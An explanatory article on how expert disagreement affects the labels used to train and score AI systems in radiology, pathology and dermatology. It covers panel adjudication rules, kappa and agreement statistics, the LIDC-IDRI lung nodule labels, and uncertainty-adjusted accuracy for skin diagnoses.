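# Specifying correct perception when human experts disagree: radiology, pathology, driving and aircraft inspection

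## What counts as the right answer when experts make the labels

Computer systems now interpret X-rays, tissue samples, street scenes and aircraft parts. Developers need images labeled with the correct answers to build these systems, and regulators need them to judge the results. For many images, the only answer available is an expert's opinion, and experts often disagree. Specifying correct perception means stating what the system should report despite that disagreement, and how to check that it did.

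Clinics screen people with diabetes for retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, using colour photographs of the back of the eye. Two ophthalmologists might disagree about a tiny dark spot in one of these photographs. One reads it as a microaneurysm, a bulge in a capillary wall and an early sign of disease, and grades the eye as mild retinopathy. The other reads it as dust on the camera lens and grades the eye as healthy. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the majority grade of three ophthalmologists with the agreed grade of three retinal specialists on 1,813 photographs. The grades differed on 193, and 39 of those disagreements were about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact. An AI grading the photograph with the spot could reasonably answer "mild", "healthy", "probably mild" or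 "take another picture".

### "Ground truth" and the reference standard

A reader is anyone who interprets an image, a slide or a machine part, such as a radiologist, pathologist, annotator or inspector. To score a reader or an AI, somebody has to choose a reference standard, which is a procedure whose result is treated as the true state of each case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines the reference standard in a glossary as the best available method for establishing the true state of whatever is being examined, and gives "gold standard" and "ground truth" as synonyms.

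The synonyms are stronger than the definition. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement taken at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of the picture from above. A radiologist's label on an X-ray is an interpretation of a picture, so in the original sense it is what ground truth was meant to check.

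A different reference standard can also give the same system a different score. Krause and colleagues measured an algorithm by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one. An intermediate version scored 0.978 against the majority vote of the three retinal specialists, and 0.960 against the grades the same three settled on after discussion. Högberg and colleagues describe a case where the categories changed instead. Investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, and it reached 74 per cent accuracy. After they merged the labels into 5 types, a newly trained model reached 92 per cent. The right set of labels depends on what the people choosing a landing site need to tell apart.

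At worst, the standard is circular. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (2025) criticised a study of AI software for dog and cat X-rays for defining the correct reading of each film as the median opinion of the radiologists and the AI itself, which meant the software was scored partly against its own readings.

Mermel (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, proposes that developers who compare a system with something less than a reference standard should claim only agreement, not accuracy. This rule is less clear in practice because, by Mermel's own account, what qualifies as a reference standard depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators, so a panel of experts qualifies once the field accepts it. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean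 for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, makes the more basic point that 94 per cent accuracy against expert labels does not mean that a system matches clinical reality 94 per cent of the time.

### Why readers disagree

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on label quality and interviews with ten people who had worked on labelling projects. It sorts labelling problems by their source, because a remedy for one kind does not fix another. Adapted to expert readers, the scheme gives four sources of disagreement: slips, missing information, unclear category boundaries and differing thresholds.

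A slip is a mistake that the reader would admit to on a second look. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 of the 193 disputed retinal photographs, the largest group, and in 63 of those the ophthalmologists' majority had graded the eye one step lower than the specialists did. A majority vote corrects some slips. Each of the three ophthalmologists alone caught 75 to 76 per cent of the photographs that the specialists judged to show moderate or worse disease, while their majority vote caught 84 per cent. But the vote still misses a lesion that two of the three readers overlook. In adjudication, readers who disagree discuss or re-examine a case until it has one label, so someone who saw the lesion can point it out to the others.

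Sometimes the image does not contain the answer. Diabetes can make the centre of the retina swell, and a flat photograph shows swelling poorly. The readers in the retinal study therefore relied on hard exudates, fatty deposits that often accompany the swelling. A proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic photographs or a scan that shows the retina in cross-section. Additional readers of the flat photograph would still be guessing, even if they all agreed, so the only remedy is better images or more of them. A speck of dust on the lens, for example, leaves the same mark on picture after picture, so a reader can identify it from the series but not from a single photograph.

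In other cases, experts see the same thing but disagree because the category is vague. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study found that the standard definitions did not settle whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease. Many of their disagreements went away once they had agreed on more precise definitions. Vagueness may also explain some of the disputes over whether a mark was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can change a grade from mild to moderate. In those disputes, the ophthalmologists graded higher than the specialists 14 times and lower 16 times. If oversights had caused them, the differences would have leaned one way, as they did when microaneurysms were missed.

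Clearer rules resolve this kind of disagreement, but they only make the labels consistent. Gitau gives the example of plasma cells, which doctors count in bone marrow to diagnose multiple myeloma, a cancer. The cells vary continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong. A committee could draw a line anywhere along that range and get its readers to agree. Harvey and colleagues warn that readers may agree perfectly while all misapplying the concept in the same way.

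The remaining source of disagreement is the threshold. Two readers may see the same shadow, share a definition of pneumonia and both put its probability at 30 per cent, yet write different reports because one calls anything above 20 per cent abnormal and the other uses a threshold of 50 per cent. In 2026 the magazine The Ophthalmologist described a Norwegian study of plus disease, an abnormal widening and twisting of the retinal vessels in premature babies. The doctors agreed well on clearly normal and clearly diseased eyes but less well on those in between. On average, they appeared to call fewer eyes abnormal than were classified as abnormal under the American reference standard.

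Prescribing one threshold for everybody works when experts differ only in convention. Some of the retinal specialists, for example, referred any patient with exudates within two disc diameters of the centre of vision (a disc diameter is the width of the optic nerve head). The protocol set the limit at one, and the panel applied the protocol. A single threshold can be harmful when experts differ in skill. The model of pneumonia diagnoses in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) suggests that radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly set a lower threshold because they are less sure of what they see. They would miss more disease if they adopted a more skilled radiologist's threshold. Differences in skill can explain 39 per cent of the variation in decisions, and in the model better training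 does more good than uniform guidelines.

Counting disagreements isn't enough to identify their sources. Showing a reader the same image again some weeks later can help, because the reader often won't repeat a slip but should still apply the same personal threshold. In the neighbouring field of language data, Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers, out of more than 80,000, that report such a check. Rank order is another clue, because readers who differ only in threshold still put a set of images in much the same order of severity.

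Once the slips are removed, the remaining disagreements are over ambiguous cases, where careful, competent readers disagree because the evidence or the definition does not settle the answer. (Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for gaps in the instructions, and call a lack of information in the data "impossibility".) People who run labelling projects often mistake ambiguous cases for slips. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting the work of many annotators and declining to pay them, which does not fix unclear instructions.

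### Three ways to fix a label

The most common way to set the right answer is to use an expert panel, in which several readers judge the image separately and their judgements are combined into one label. A panel can be used for any image, and it removes many slips. But the readers cannot see what the image does not show. The rule for combining their opinions also affects the result, as Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) found with chest X-rays in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*.

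Labels can also come from evidence beyond the original image. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* (2020) lists tissue analysis, follow-up examinations, a different kind of scan and the patient's eventual outcome. A label confirmed by follow-up, such as a cancer diagnosed within two years of a breast screening, depends much less on anyone's opinion of the original image, but it doesn't establish whether the cancer was visible there. A tumour found after eighteen months may have left no visible trace on the first image, and the reader who passed that image then counts as wrong for not reporting something they could not have seen. Tissue analysis doesn't always provide a definitive answer either. In endometriosis, where tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it, surgery with or without tissue analysis has long served as the reference standard. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026)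 argues that developers have to justify even this choice because of its known limits.

The last way is to make test cases whose right answer is known in advance. Researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans, and aircraft inspectors practise on metal parts with cracks of known size. Experts don't need to vote on whether the flaw is present, but the test case may not resemble the real thing. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* (2026), on software that measures curvature of the penis for surgeons who correct it, notes that 3D-printed models have exactly known angles but do not represent real surgery, and recommends a panel of three specialists instead.

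### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal cases that a reader finds, and specificity is the share of truly normal cases that a reader calls normal. Calculating either one requires a reference standard for which cases are abnormal. Kappa needs no reference standard because it measures how much readers agree with each other beyond the agreement expected by chance.

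kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers look at 100 images. Both say "abnormal" on 5 and "normal" on 85, and they disagree on the other 10, with each reader calling five of those abnormal. They agree on 90 per cent of the images. But each reader calls 10 images abnormal and 90 normal, and if they assigned those labels at random, they would both say "abnormal" 1 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both say "normal" 81 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.90). Chance agreement is therefore 82 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

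Suppose one of the two readers is the reference standard for the other. The other reader found 5 of the 10 images that the reference reader called abnormal, a sensitivity of 50 per cent, and agreed on 85 of the 90 called normal, a specificity of 94 per cent. The result is the same whichever reader is the reference. An AI that copied the first reader exactly would score 100 per cent against that reader, but its sensitivity against the second would be 50 per cent.

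Kappa depends on how common the abnormality is. If the readers had agreed on 45 abnormal and 45 normal images and split on 10, agreement would still be 90 per cent and kappa would be 0.80. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected 103,592 chest X-ray readings from 501 radiologists. An enlarged heart appeared in 33.7 per cent of the readings and fluid in the lungs in 4.6 per cent. If readers agreed equally often about both findings, kappa would be lower for the fluid. Harvey and colleagues report that no threshold for a "good" kappa is generally accepted. For ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements between neighbouring grades less than those between distant ones.

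### What it takes to specify perception

A specification of perception states the inputs, the required output, and the test for whether a system meets the requirement. Högberg and colleagues describe creating a ground truth in nearly the same terms, as defining the problem, the input values and the desired outputs.

For the retinal photograph, the input might be one flat colour picture without the patient's history. Labels from readers who saw the medical record may then be unfair, because they may rely on facts that the AI never receives. The output might be one of five grades, from no retinopathy to the most advanced stage, or a probability for each grade. Gitau imagines a system that puts 52 per cent on "plasma cell" and 48 per cent on another cell type. If the specification asks for a single label, the system reports "plasma cell" and the doctor never learns that the two probabilities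 were nearly equal.

The test might require 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity for moderate or worse disease, measured against the agreed grade of three retinal specialists. Krause and colleagues' final algorithm would pass, at 97.1 and 92.3 per cent, but their three ophthalmologists would all fail because their sensitivities were near 75 per cent. The ophthalmologists raised fewer false alarms, though, with specificities of 97.5 to 99.1 per cent, and the developers had set the algorithm's threshold low to suit screening. On the five-grade scale, the algorithm's weighted kappa was 0.84, level with the best of the three ophthalmologists. Much of the gap between pass and fail in this hypothetical test therefore comes from the different thresholds the algorithm and the ophthalmologists used for calling disease moderate or worse.

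A test also needs a rule for ambiguous cases. The chordee paper proposes that researchers flag cases on which the experts' measurements differ widely, for example by more than 10 degrees, and check how much those cases affect the result, instead of forcing a single label on them. Leaving them out is easier, but it makes both the readers and the system being tested look better than they are. In the first example above, dropping the ten images on which the readers disagree removes two-thirds of the images that at least one reader called abnormal. The readers agree on all ninety that remain, so kappa rises from 0.44 to 1.

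## Chest X-rays: how a panel of radiologists settles a disagreement

A chest X-ray flattens the heart, lungs and ribs into one image, and many patients never have the CT scan that would show whether the radiologist read the X-ray correctly. Developers of AI for chest X-rays therefore usually take their labels from an expert panel. Duggan and colleagues at Google Health and Stanford tested how much those labels depend on who sits on the panel and on the rule for combining the members' opinions.

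### Two panels read the same X-rays

The researchers took 1,100 frontal X-rays, one per patient, from five hospitals in India. Any single abnormality is rare in ordinary practice, so they used the hospitals' written reports to select 500 probably abnormal X-rays and 600 probably normal ones. The radiologists looked for six findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy patch where the lung should hold air), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs, counted only if at least moderate), fractures, nodules (small round spots) and pneumothorax (air that has leaked out around the lung).

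Nine board-certified US radiologists were split into two groups, one of four and one of five. For each X-ray, three radiologists picked at random from each group formed that group's panel, so six people read every image. They first worked alone, marking each finding as present or absent, with a "hedge" option for nodules and pneumothorax. Each panel then discussed its disagreements without contact with the other panel.

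Without CT scans to check the readings, the experiment could show only whether two panels gave the same answer, not which panel was right. Duggan and colleagues measured this agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa but can be used when the set of readers changes. Low values look worse than they are because most X-rays lack any given finding. Even at an alpha of about 0.3, the raw agreement was above 70 per cent.

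The table shows the alpha between two single readers and between the two panels under three rules. A majority vote counts a finding as present if at least two of the three readers marked it, while the "any reader" rule requires only one. The last column uses the labels the panels reached after discussion.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
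| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

A majority vote beat single readers on every finding, and it was the best rule for opacity and nodules. The any-reader rule did best for fractures and pneumothorax, and discussion did best for oedema and cardiomegaly.

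The reasons the readers disagreed explain this pattern. With fractures, some readers had overlooked a subtle break, and when a colleague marked one, it was usually there. With opacity, all the readers could see the cloudy patch but disagreed about what to call it. Under the any-reader rule, the label then depends on whoever uses the word most freely, so two panels agreed no better than two individuals. With oedema, readers disagreed mostly about how much faint haziness was enough.

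Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend a different rule for each kind of finding. They favour the any-reader rule for fractures and, less strongly, for pneumothorax. For oedema and cardiomegaly, they suggest agreeing on written thresholds and then seeking a consensus. They say a majority vote may be enough for nodules and types of opacity, but that these findings may need another kind of scan. No rule brought the alpha for nodules above 0.37.

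### Discussion without a meeting

The radiologists held the discussion on a website and joined it at different times, so Duggan and colleagues call the process asynchronous adjudication. The process began with the three independent readings. If the readers agreed on every finding, including details such as location and severity, the case was closed.

If the three radiologists disagreed, the X-ray went back to all of them, in random order. Each reopened it, saw the others' anonymous labels and comments, and entered a new label and comment. A round ended once all three had done this. The panel stopped when it agreed or after two rounds, by which time it had produced up to nine readings of the image. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The group of four continued for up to three more rounds, to see whether longer discussion helped.

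The panels resolved 88 per cent of their disagreements within two rounds, and the first round changed the most labels. In one case, two of the three readers had judged a heart to be normal in size. The third posted the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's width, and the other two changed their minds. In another case, some readers had missed a fracture of the second right rib and accepted it as soon as a colleague pointed it out.

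### Do readers correct each other or give in?

Those two cases look like corrections. But readers can also agree on a label because one of them gave way, and the label doesn't show which happened. Crane, Pedoia and Majumdar (2021), who tested a method of pooling radiologists' opinions modelled on bee swarms, warn that less dominant members of a group may not express their true opinions. Hiding the readers' names, as Duggan and colleagues did, removes the pressure to defer to senior colleagues, but a reader can still see that the panel is split two to one.

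The comparison between panels is the best evidence here that discussion does more than make radiologists conform to their own colleagues. The two panels never communicated, so conformity within each panel should not have brought them closer together. But after discussion, alpha between the panels rose from 0.64 to 0.74 for fractures and from 0.30 to 0.44 for oedema. Something in the images, or in the training the radiologists shared, led both panels towards the same answers.

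For other findings, discussion settled disputes within each panel but brought the two panels no closer to each other. Agreement between the panels on pneumothorax stayed at 0.51. Agreement on nodules fell because one panel tended to hedge about possible nodules where the other called them absent, and the analysis counted a hedge as present. On one X-ray, some readers on each panel saw a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others did not. After discussion, one panel concluded that it was there and the other that it was not. A developer who had hired only one panel would have received a firm label, with no sign that the case was ambiguous.

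Krause and colleagues compared three retinal specialists' majority vote on eye photographs with the grades the same three agreed on after discussion. Measured against the agreed grades, the vote missed 11.9 per cent of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. This suggests that discussion recovers missed disease, but because the agreed grades were the standard, the figure would be the same if one specialist had talked the other two into the higher grade.

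Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, had four chest radiologists mark nodules on 30 lung CT scans, first alone and then with everyone's anonymous marks on view. They didn't have to agree. In the first round, 71 lesions had at least one radiologist's mark as a nodule of 3 millimetres or more, and 24 had all four. In the second round, the total fell to 59, of which 27 had all four marks and 17 still had only one. Seeing the others' marks changed some minds, but the radiologists often kept their own view. Some of the unanimity that adjudication produces therefore probably comes from requiring a single label.

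### The arithmetic of a panel

A small panel cannot settle a question that divides the profession, even if every reader is honest. Suppose 60 per cent of all qualified radiologists would call a particular X-ray abnormal, and three qualified radiologists, picked at random, vote on it independently. The probability that all three call it abnormal is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 per cent, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority label is therefore "abnormal" 64.8 per cent of the time.

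A second panel picked the same way has the same chance of saying yes, so the two panels disagree 2 × 0.648 × 0.352, or about 46 per cent, of the time. Two single radiologists would disagree 48 per cent of the time, so tripling the number of readers lowers the disagreement rate by only about two percentage points.

Panels reduce disagreement much more on easier images. If 90 per cent of radiologists would say yes, two individuals disagree 18 per cent of the time and two panels only 5 per cent. On the image where 60 per cent would say yes, adding readers helps slowly. Two panels of five still disagree 43 per cent of the time, and a panel would need roughly 65 readers to have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority of the profession.

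The same calculations show why the any-reader rule suits fractures. If 60 per cent of radiologists would notice a subtle break, at least one of three will notice it 93.6 per cent of the time, and two such panels will disagree on only 12 per cent of these images. The rule is less consistent for a hazy patch that 20 per cent of radiologists would call an opacity. Two any-reader panels will disagree about it half the time, compared with 19 per cent for two majority panels.

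Many developers use two readers and call in a third only when the first two disagree. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* used this method with readers who saw no CT scans or later records, and the first two disagreed on 4.74 per cent of cases. For a yes-or-no finding, if the third reader judges independently, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, so an image that 60 per cent of radiologists would call abnormal is still labelled abnormal 64.8 per cent of the time.

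### The limit on an AI's score

This limits how well any AI can expect to score. On the 60 per cent image, the best strategy is to answer "abnormal" every time, which matches a newly picked panel 64.8 per cent of the time. Even an AI that knew what every radiologist thought of the image could do no better. If a panel would call an image abnormal with probability *q*, the limit for that image is *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger, and the limit for a whole test is the average over its images. A test with 900 X-rays on which all radiologists agree and 100 on which they split 60 to 40 has a limit of 96.5 per cent.

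The limit applies only if the AI has no information about the particular radiologists on the panel. If the same radiologists label both the training and test images, an AI can learn their habits and score above the limit without reading X-rays any better.

Individual radiologists score lower still. One who says "abnormal" 60 per cent of the time on these 100 divided images matches the panel only 53 per cent of the time. An AI that always gives the more popular answer would beat that radiologist by 12 percentage points. The whole gap would come from the AI giving the popular answer every time, whereas radiologists vary, and not from the AI seeing anything the radiologist missed.

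An AI that detects more than the panel has the opposite problem. Suppose CT scans confirm a small pneumothorax in 100 patients, each so faint on X-ray that only 30 per cent of radiologists would report it. A majority panel of three would label about 22 of the X-rays as positive and 78 as negative. An AI that correctly reported all 100 would be scored as making 78 false alarms, while one that copied the panel would get a perfect score despite missing 78 patients. Adding readers makes this worse, because a majority of five would label only about 16 as positive. Under the any-reader rule, a panel of three would label about 66 as positive.

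Evidence from outside the X-ray can show that such an AI is right. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* describes labels made in two steps. Radiologists first used each patient's CT scan to establish which abnormalities were present, so this finding didn't depend on reading the X-ray. They then looked at the X-ray and judged whether each abnormality was reasonably identifiable there. This second step still depends on opinion, because an AI may pick up a sign that the radiologists consider invisible.

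### Scores when five radiologists set the answer

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how disagreement among radiologists affects scores on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently labelled each of its 500 test images, and their majority answer served as the reference standard. Elangovan and colleagues scored three other radiologists and four general-purpose AI models against that standard on nine findings, then sorted the results by how much the first five had agreed.

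The three radiologists matched the label 95 per cent of the time on average when the five were unanimous, but 63 per cent of the time when the five had split three to two. The lower figure is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The AI models' weaknesses were also harder to see on images that split the panel. On the 345 images where the five radiologists agreed about whether support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, were present, the other three radiologists were right 98 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 was right 72 per cent of the time. On the 50 images where the five had split three to two, the scores were 67 and 62 per cent, so the gap shrank from 26 points to 5. Gemini 3 also had a slightly higher F1 score than the radiologists on the split images, at 0.75 against 0.72. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct.

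Elangovan and colleagues make a similar point about enlarged hearts. Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists over all 500 images, with an F1 of 0.66 against their 0.68, but on the unanimous images it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one for support devices.

They explain the pattern by treating each expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. They assume that the right answer is the majority label, that a new expert agrees with it as often as the original panel did, and that the label on one image does not influence the label on another. After a three-to-two split, a new expert should be right 60 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent observed. On 100 such images, an expert's chance of scoring 80 per cent or more is about one in 60,000. If nine in ten experts agree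 on each image, the chance is 99 per cent.

The second assumption is the weakest, because five votes give only a rough estimate of opinion across the profession. If 80 per cent of radiologists would call an image abnormal, a panel of five will still split three to two for "abnormal" about a fifth of the time, and will vote "abnormal" unanimously a third of the time. If the profession is divided 60 to 40, a new radiologist would match the majority of a split panel only 52 per cent of the time, because that majority often holds the profession's minority view. The observed rate of 63 per cent suggests that opinion on many of the split images was less evenly divided than the panel's vote.

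Elangovan and colleagues recommend that developers collect several opinions per image and report results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts score poorly. For yes-or-no findings, they would not judge a system on an overall score below 80 per cent alone. The support devices show why this is sensible advice for comparing systems, but it doesn't help an AI that detects more than the panel. Their calculation treats a radiologist's dissent as chance, yet in Duggan and colleagues' experiment a lone reader who reported a fracture usually persuaded the others. An AI that finds a fracture seen by only one of five radiologists loses a point on an image that counts as fairly certain.

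### Keeping the disagreement: the LIDC-IDRI lung scans

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping a distribution of labels, as researchers have done with skin photographs, or by publishing every reader's marks, instead of forcing a single label. The best-known collection that includes every reader's marks is LIDC-IDRI, built by the consortium that also ran the 30-scan study of lung nodules. Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*, describe the full set of 1,018 CT scans, each read by four radiologists at four institutions.

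The radiologists again marked the scans alone, then saw each other's anonymous marks and could change their own, but nobody asked them to agree. The organisers left the word "nodule" undefined because they doubted that it names a single thing that can be defined in words. They saw it as covering a spectrum of abnormalities, and they wanted the collection to record which of these each radiologist counted as nodules.

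Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, all four marked 928 (35 per cent) that way, and only one did so for 777. Part of the disagreement was about size. If marks for smaller nodules also count, all four agreed that 1,547 of these lesions (58 per cent) were nodules.

A lone mark in this collection means something different from a lone vote in a blind reading, because the other three radiologists had to inspect every nodule a colleague marked. They presumably saw the lesion and decided that it was not a nodule. Armato and colleagues warn that this review makes the four sets of marks dependent on one another, so the panel arithmetic above does not apply to them directly.

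Anyone testing a nodule-finding AI on the collection must decide which marks count, from only the 928 lesions with four marks to all 2,669. An earlier experiment shows how much this choice can affect the results. In *Assessment of radiologist performance* (2009), four chest radiologists independently marked 25 scans, and the investigators formed different panels of two or three from these four. Depending on the panel and the rule for which marks counted, the scans contained between 15 and 89 "true" nodules, and the average sensitivity of the remaining radiologists ranged from 51.0 to 83.2 per cent.

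Researchers have also used LIDC-IDRI to train AI to tell cancerous nodules from harmless ones. They rely on the radiologists' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how likely each nodule was to be malignant. The radiologists had no clinical information and rated every nodule as if the patient were a 60-year-old male smoker.

Later papers have turned these ratings into labels in ways that can contradict each other. If the four radiologists rated a nodule 3, 3, 3 and 4, *Interpretative Computer-aided Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2021) labels it malignant because the average, 3.25, is above 3. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* (2022) uses the median, 3, so it labels the nodule "uncertain" and excludes it. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) treats each radiologist's rating as a separate record and discards the 3s, leaving one record of a nodule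 at higher risk of malignancy.

Excluding nodules with middling ratings can remove a large share of the data. *Diagnose Like a Radiologist* excluded 612 of 2,557 nodules (24 per cent), and *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) excluded 949 of 2,505 (38 per cent). *Fusion of Radiomics and Gated Graph Attention Network* also left them out of its scores. The AI is then tested only on nodules about which the radiologists leaned one way or the other, although a doctor is more likely to want help with the rest. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning* cautions that excluding indeterminate nodules does not make a system more reliable in the clinic, where they still turn up.

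Even the remaining nodules are labeled by how suspicious they looked, not by whether they were cancer. The collection includes a diagnosis for only 268 of its 1,018 scans, and most of these diagnoses are recorded for the patient without being linked to a particular nodule. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) found 77 cases with cancer and 36 without, all confirmed by tissue analysis or follow-up.

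## Skin photographs: scoring an AI against a range of expert opinions

Most researchers who used the LIDC-IDRI lung scans had four opinions on each nodule but reduced them to one label before scoring an AI. The score can instead reflect the disagreement. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) worked out how to do this for photographs of skin conditions.

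Dermatologists diagnose many rashes and growths by eye, so the reference standard is often just their opinion. The dataset held 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, with up to three photographs per case, and 1,939 of them formed the test set. At least three dermatologists reviewed each case. The AI had to choose among 419 conditions.

Each dermatologist named the conditions that might explain the photographs and rated their confidence in each. Doctors differ in how they use such rating scales, so the researchers kept only the order of the conditions. Doctors call this ranked list, which sometimes has ties, a differential diagnosis.

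Six dermatologists each ranked possible diagnoses for one of the difficult cases. Two put haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, alone in first place. One named only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another ranked the two equally with a third condition. Melanoma was on five of the six lists and haemangioma on four.

### How ranked lists become one label

The usual method is inverse rank normalization. A condition gets one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third of a point for each third place, and so on. Tied conditions split the points for their place. The researchers add up each condition's points from all the readers and divide by the total for all conditions. Stutz and colleagues call the resulting shares plausibilities.

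In the case above, haemangioma gets 33 per cent and melanoma 27 per cent. The standard test keeps only the top condition, so the label is "haemangioma". An AI that suggests three conditions gets full marks if haemangioma is one of them, whether or not it mentions melanoma.

The label can also depend on how a reader fills in the form. In another case, one dermatologist tied two conditions for first place, a second tied two different ones, and a third named only cellulitis, a skin infection. No two named the same condition, but cellulitis becomes the label because the third dermatologist gave it a whole point, while the other two split theirs.

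The shares also don't show how many people gave an opinion. A split of 50 to 37.5 to 12.5 looks the same whether it came from three or three hundred dermatologists.

### Two statistical alternatives

Suppose three dermatologists look at a dark spot that could be a haemangioma, a melanoma or an ordinary mole:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Haemangioma | Mole |
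| B | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| C | Melanoma | none |

Haemangioma gets 2 points, melanoma 1.5 and the mole 0.5, so their shares are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 per cent.

The probabilistic version of inverse rank normalization treats these shares as a best guess. It draws many alternative sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. The distribution needs one number per condition, which Stutz and colleagues get by multiplying each share by a reliability parameter, γ. If γ is 8, the numbers are 4 for haemangioma, 3 for melanoma and 1 for the mole, so the three lists count as much as eight readers who each named a single condition. With only eight opinions, the draws vary a lot, and melanoma has the largest share in some of them.

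Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights of 1, ½ and ⅓ seem arbitrary, because they don't come from any account of how dermatologists produce their lists. The Plackett-Luce model supplies one. It assumes that a reader picks a first choice at random, with each condition's chance equal to its plausibility, then removes that condition and picks again from the rest in proportion to their plausibilities. If λ stands for plausibility, the chance that a reader lists haemangioma and then melanoma is:

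λ(haemangioma) × λ(melanoma) ÷ (1 − λ(haemangioma))

With the shares above, that is 0.5 × 0.375 ÷ 0.5, or 37.5 per cent. The researchers work in the other direction, starting with the lists and estimating the plausibilities that would make them likely. For the invented case, the best fit is 67 per cent for haemangioma, 22 per cent for melanoma and 11 per cent for the mole. Melanoma's share is lower than under inverse rank normalization because two of the three dermatologists preferred haemangioma to it. Inverse rank normalization still gave melanoma half a point from one of those two. As with the first method, the researchers draw many sets of plausibilities instead of keeping only the best fit.

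### How far to trust the readers

The reliability parameter, γ, sets how closely the draws cluster around the best guess. When γ is infinite, the draws are all identical and the method reduces to the standard test. The Plackett-Luce version has no convenient equivalent of γ, so Stutz and colleagues imitated higher reliability by entering each dermatologist's list several times.

The lists alone can't show what the reliability should be. The three lists above could come from excellent dermatologists looking at an ambiguous photograph or careless ones looking at a clear photograph. A larger dataset would show which dermatologists tend to agree with their colleagues, but colleagues can make the same mistake. Stutz and colleagues therefore ran the evaluation with γ from 10 to 100, and with each list entered between one and ten times, and treated the results as scenarios for how much to trust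 the dermatologists.

### Annotation certainty and adjusted accuracy

Once the computer has made its draws, the two main measures are simple to calculate:

certainty of a condition = share of draws in which it has the highest plausibility

annotation certainty of a case = the highest certainty of any condition

uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = share of draws in which the top condition is in the AI's answer, averaged over all cases

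For the invented case with γ at 8, haemangioma has the highest plausibility in 64 per cent of draws, melanoma in 33 per cent and the mole in 3 per cent. The annotation certainty is therefore 0.64. The table compares the standard and adjusted scores for four possible AI answers, then repeats the calculation with γ at 80.

| AI's answer | Standard score | Adjusted, γ = 8 | Adjusted, γ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
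| Haemangioma | 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Melanoma | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Haemangioma or mole | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Haemangioma or melanoma | 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The standard test gives the last two answers the same score, although one of them leaves out the cancer. The adjusted scores differ, but the score for "haemangioma" rises from 0.64 to 0.89 only because somebody decided to trust the dermatologists more.

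The same thing happened with the real case that split the six dermatologists. One AI's top three conditions included haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. Both AIs would pass the standard test. The first scored 0.70 under Plackett-Luce and 0.52 under the probabilistic version of inverse rank normalization, while the second scored 1.00 and 0.99.

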